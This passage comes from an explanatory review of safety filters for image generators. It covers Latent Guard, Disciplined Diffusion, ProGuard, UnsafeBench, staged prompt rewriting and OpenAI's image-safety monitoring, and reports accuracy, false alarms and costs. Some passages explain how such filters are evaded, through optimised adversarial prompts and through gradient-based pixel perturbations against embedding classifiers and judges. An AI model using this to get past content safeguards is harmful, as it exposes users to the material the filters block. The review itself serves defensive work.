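| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.867 |

Latent Guard took about a millisecond per prompt, compared with 383 for the language model. Much of its advantage came from the harmless rewrites. For prompts that used synonyms, removing these rewrites lowered the chance that a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one from 0.914 to 0.607.

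The last column is less impressive than it looks because Liu and colleagues had added the new concepts to the list before the test. It shows that a developer can ban a new concept without retraining, but the filter still depends on the list. When they removed half of the concepts, accuracy on a separate set of prompts fell from 0.794 to 0.600. The adversarial test is also fairly easy for Latent Guard, which takes prompt embeddings as input. An optimiser had given each attack prompt nearly the same embedding as an openly harmful one, but the attack did not target Latent Guard's new layer.

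Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier with the same architecture and the same frozen encoder. It needs no concept list, but it scored 0.737 on that separate set, barely above raw CLIP similarity at 0.726. On another set it scored 0.654, clearly above raw similarity at 0.526 but below Latent Guard at 0.701.

False alarms are a bigger problem than these balanced tests suggest. *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) reports that Latent Guard refused 13.5 per cent of 3,000 ordinary COCO captions.

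### Disciplined Diffusion

In *Disciplined Diffusion* (May 2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared each prompt with whole sets of examples. They argue that it is easier for an attacker to push a prompt just below one threshold than to make it resemble harmless prompts in general.

A small network first transforms the prompt's frozen CLIP embedding. It was trained to place harmful prompts near each other and away from harmless ones. The program then finds the 11 nearest harmful examples and the 11 nearest harmless ones in its library and combines each set's similarities to the prompt into one number. A second small network turns the two numbers into a safety score.

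If the score is too low, the program generates the image but doesn't show the unedited version to the user. It disturbs one patch at a time, measures how much the image's similarity to the harmful examples falls, and blurs the patches that cause the largest drops. Returning the edited picture gives attackers no explicit refusal to learn from, although they can still see whether it shows what they wanted.

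On four sets of sexual prompts, the method reduced the number of nude body parts NudeNet detected by 96.7 to 99.7 per cent compared with no defence. The Stable Diffusion checker reduced it by 71 to 75 per cent. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score hardly changed (24.45 against 24.56).

Other results in the paper are less favourable. When Zhang and colleagues varied the safety threshold, between 14 and 24 per cent of harmful prompts still produced an image that the Stable Diffusion checker classified as harmful. On one set, the program flagged 99 per cent of the prompts, but 18 per cent still produced such images, so nearly all of those failures came from the editing step. Raising the threshold reduced the share of prompts flagged, although the published rule implies the opposite.

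In a test of its components, the full method removed 92.8 per cent of nudity, but the main results give 99.5 per cent for the same prompt set. Without the reshaping network, removal fell to 83.2 per cent. The exact figures are hard to rely on, but the comparison suggests that reshaping the embeddings helps.

### Judging an image against a written policy

A service can give a vision-language model its written policy along with each image, and change a rule by editing a sentence. In principle, such a model can also examine how the parts of a scene relate, which a single cosine similarity captures poorly.

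Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, trained a judge of this kind with 7 billion weights, more than 20 times as many as CLIP's large image encoder. Three other models chose the harm categories for the 87,000 training examples by majority vote. The policy listed 11 broad categories and 28 narrower ones. Training repeatedly shuffled the category numbers and deleted some categories, so the judge had to use the list it was given rather than a memorised one.

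On LlavaGuard's image test, ProGuard scored an F1 of 0.743, compared with 0.752 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.737 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.550 for Llama Guard 4. These are 2024 and 2025 models, so the scores probably understate what a judge built on a current model could do. ProGuard writes about 52 tokens of reasoning before each answer, compared with 114 for a version the team first trained on another model's explanations.

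To simulate new kinds of harm, Yu and colleagues removed half of a policy's categories and asked models whether each unsafe example fitted any that remained. On the two image tests, ProGuard's F1 scores for identifying examples that didn't fit were 0.669 and 0.576, compared with 0.571 and 0.484 for GPT-4o-mini and below 0.2 on both for Gemini 2.5 Flash. General-purpose models tended to force these examples into one of the remaining categories, which may matter little in a filter if the image is blocked anyway.

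This experiment is weak evidence about truly new harms, because ProGuard's training had covered most of these kinds of harm and only their entries in the policy were missing. ProGuard also did worse with an unfamiliar policy, choosing the right category for 76.0 per cent of images under its own policy but only 29.9 per cent under LlavaGuard's, where Gemini scored 48.5 per cent. The images differed as well, but Gemini scored higher on LlavaGuard's test than on ProGuard's, so ProGuard's drop probably reflects its training. A service that writes its own policy should test the judge on that policy.

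### Embedding filters and judges on the same images

Qu and colleagues' UnsafeBench tests both kinds of detector on the same images. The Stable Diffusion checker came fairly close to GPT-4V on sexual images, but GPT-4V could also judge the other ten categories. *T2ISafety* (2025), a later benchmark for image generators, also describes CLIP-based evaluators as limited and vision-language models as promising but in need of more work on accuracy and stability.

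Across the detectors in UnsafeBench, average F1 scores were close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. GPT-4V missed some neo-Nazi tattoo symbols, which are small and require cultural knowledge to recognize.

A model used as a judge may also apply its own standards instead of the written ones. Qu and colleagues therefore asked each model about every image in three ways. They first asked only for a verdict, then gave the policy's definitions, and finally told the model to forget its own definition of unsafe images and use the one provided.

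The team fine-tuned LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on their labelled images, many of them AI-generated. The resulting detector, PerspectiveVision, was the most effective on five other datasets.

### A cheap check before a slow one

Running a judge on every image is wasteful when nearly all of them are harmless. In the earlier example of a million images, a distance rule flagged 950 of the 1,000 harmful images and 29,970 harmless ones. GPT-4V cost $20 per 1,000 images in 2024. At that price, judging only the flagged images would cost about $620, compared with $20,000 for the full million.

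Suppose the judge confirms 95 per cent of the harmful images it sees and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The service then blocks about 1,500 harmless images instead of 29,970. It also misses about 97 harmful images instead of 50, because

share caught = (share the cheap check flags) × (share of those the judge confirms)

Images that pass the distance check never reach the judge. A developer should therefore set a lower threshold for a distance used to send images to a judge than for one used to block them outright, and accept the extra false alarms.

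Lee and colleagues built a staged system for rewriting prompts. Its cheap stage is a language model's score, not a distance, and embeddings serve only to keep the rewritten prompt close to the original. The system works as follows:

1. A language model answers whether the prompt is safe (A) or unsafe (B). The program converts the probabilities of the two letters into a score from 0 to 1.
2. If the score exceeds a tolerance τ, the language model proposes 16 rewrites and scores them. The program picks the best one and may repeat the search from there.
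3. The generator makes an image from the chosen prompt, and a vision-language model scores the image by the same A-or-B question.
4. If the image's score is above τ, the program tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

The program picks the rewrite c′ of prompt c that has the lowest value of

d(c, c′) + α · max(0, score(c′) − τ)

where d is the angle between the two prompts' embeddings. This is a hinge loss plus a penalty for changing the prompt, which T2S2's loss lacks. With the default values α = 20 and τ = 0.05, a rewrite 0.2 radians away with a score of 0.15 gets 2.2. One that is 0.6 radians away with a score of 0.04 gets 0.6, so the program prefers it.

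Scoring candidates from their text, without generating an image for each, cut the average time per prompt from 1.93 to 0.38 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The text score doesn't always match the judge's decision. In a test with 1,000 harmful prompts, 44 led to images that the judge accepted, and the 50 prompts with the lowest text scores included 29 of these. In this system, missing the other 15 would only add time, because the judge checks each finished image. However, the published procedure returns the last image after the final attempt even if the judge has rejected it.

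On I2P, the share of inappropriate images fell from 36 to 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for SAFREE and 16 for Latent Guard. The graders were Q16 and NudeNet, which the system doesn't use. The program left 97.7 per cent of ordinary captions unchanged.

### How far the outputs must change

Lee and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much any safety method must alter a model's outputs. It uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

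TV(G, G*) = max over all sets A of |G(A) − G*(A)|

Let G* be the original model's distribution of images for a prompt and G the distribution after a safety method has changed it. The unsafe images form one such set, so their probability can't change by more than TV. Hence

P(unsafe under G) ≥ P(unsafe under G*) − TV(G, G*)

If a prompt gives unsafe images 60 per cent of the time and the developer wants 5 per cent, the total variation between the original and modified output distributions must be at least 0.55. A method reaches this minimum by moving 55 percentage points of probability from unsafe images to safe ones and changing nothing else. The same limit holds for averages over all prompts and for any method, including a filter that replaces images with black squares.

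The result is consistent with making a model safer without damaging harmless requests. Suppose 1 per cent of prompts are risky and each gives unsafe images 60 per cent of the time. Reducing that rate to 5 per cent requires an average change of only 0.0055 over all prompts, and a selective method can make all of it on the risky ones. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, methods that removed more harmful images tended to change harmless ones more. Their own system is an exception, so the pattern probably reflects how the other methods work.

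A large change also doesn't guarantee safety, since a method could replace one unsafe picture with another. A second theorem shows that if every rewritten prompt has a true unsafe rate of at most τ, so does the whole system. This guarantee doesn't apply to the working system, because the program can't measure true rates and relies on the two models' scores instead.

### Thresholds, training gaps and optimisation

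All these methods need a threshold, and a score between 0 and 1 is no easier to interpret than a cosine until someone calibrates it. At τ = 0.05, Lee and colleagues' judge accepted 4.4 per cent of images from the 1,000 harmful prompts, whereas Q16 and NudeNet accepted about half of those from similar prompts. Estimates of how common harm is also vary between graders. In the tests by Poppi and colleagues, LlavaGuard's estimates differed from those of NudeNet and Q16.

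Training a classifier on labelled data replaces the gaps in a concept list with gaps in the training set. The training can also depend on embedding distances. For example, ProGuard's reward for naming a missing category uses a frozen sentence encoder to compare the proposed name with a list of synonyms, with similarity thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7. People agreed with the reward's ranking of two names more than 80 per cent of the time.

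A classifier on frozen embeddings is also about as vulnerable to optimised attacks as a distance rule. If J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives with respect to the pixels, the gradient of the distance rule's score c · f(x) is Jᵀc, and the gradient of the classifier's score w · f(x) is Jᵀw. Both gradients pass through the same encoder, so an invisible pixel pattern that shifts the embedding can lower either score. In Qu and colleagues' tests, vision-language judges were more resilient than conventional classifiers, but attackers with access to the judges' weights could still fool them. Detectors trained from scratch, such as NudeNet, were the most vulnerable.

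### What large services used in 2026

OpenAI relies mainly on models that apply a policy. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, language models check each request before generation. A "safety reasoning model" that accepts text and images then monitors all of the generator's inputs and every image it produces. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card, from April, describes the same kind of monitor. Neither card describes a comparison with stored concept vectors, though an undisclosed component could use one. OpenAI has since published a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6 on its *Deployment safety* page.

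OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images and tested the complete system with them. With the main 2.5 model, 77.0 per cent of the prompts led to a safe image, the system blocked 21.9 per cent, and 1.09 per cent led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. This last figure was 1.41 per cent with the second 2.5 model and 1.64 per cent with the previous version, but the differences are not statistically significant.

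Protection varied by type of harm. Among prompts that didn't end in a safe image, the system blocked 99.4 per cent of sexual prompts and 78 per cent of those about wrongdoing, such as crime. OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may contain errors. The published tables don't show how often the system refuses harmless requests, so they aren't enough to judge whether it is better overall than a simpler filter.

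Smaller developers can use a moderation model that OpenAI offers for free. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the model, which accepts text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category. A developer can use the flags or set different thresholds on the scores.

Services combine several methods to detect child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes hash matching for known files and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, for possible new material in uploads. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, Google offers a classifier that ranks images and videos by how urgently they need review, and a person then makes the final judgement.

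Embeddings still have a practical advantage, because a company can classify them without storing illegal images. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a commercial classifier, also developed with Thorn, that computes an embedding of each file, permanently deletes the file and classifies only the embedding. Independent evidence about such products is scarce. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images exist, and their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests.
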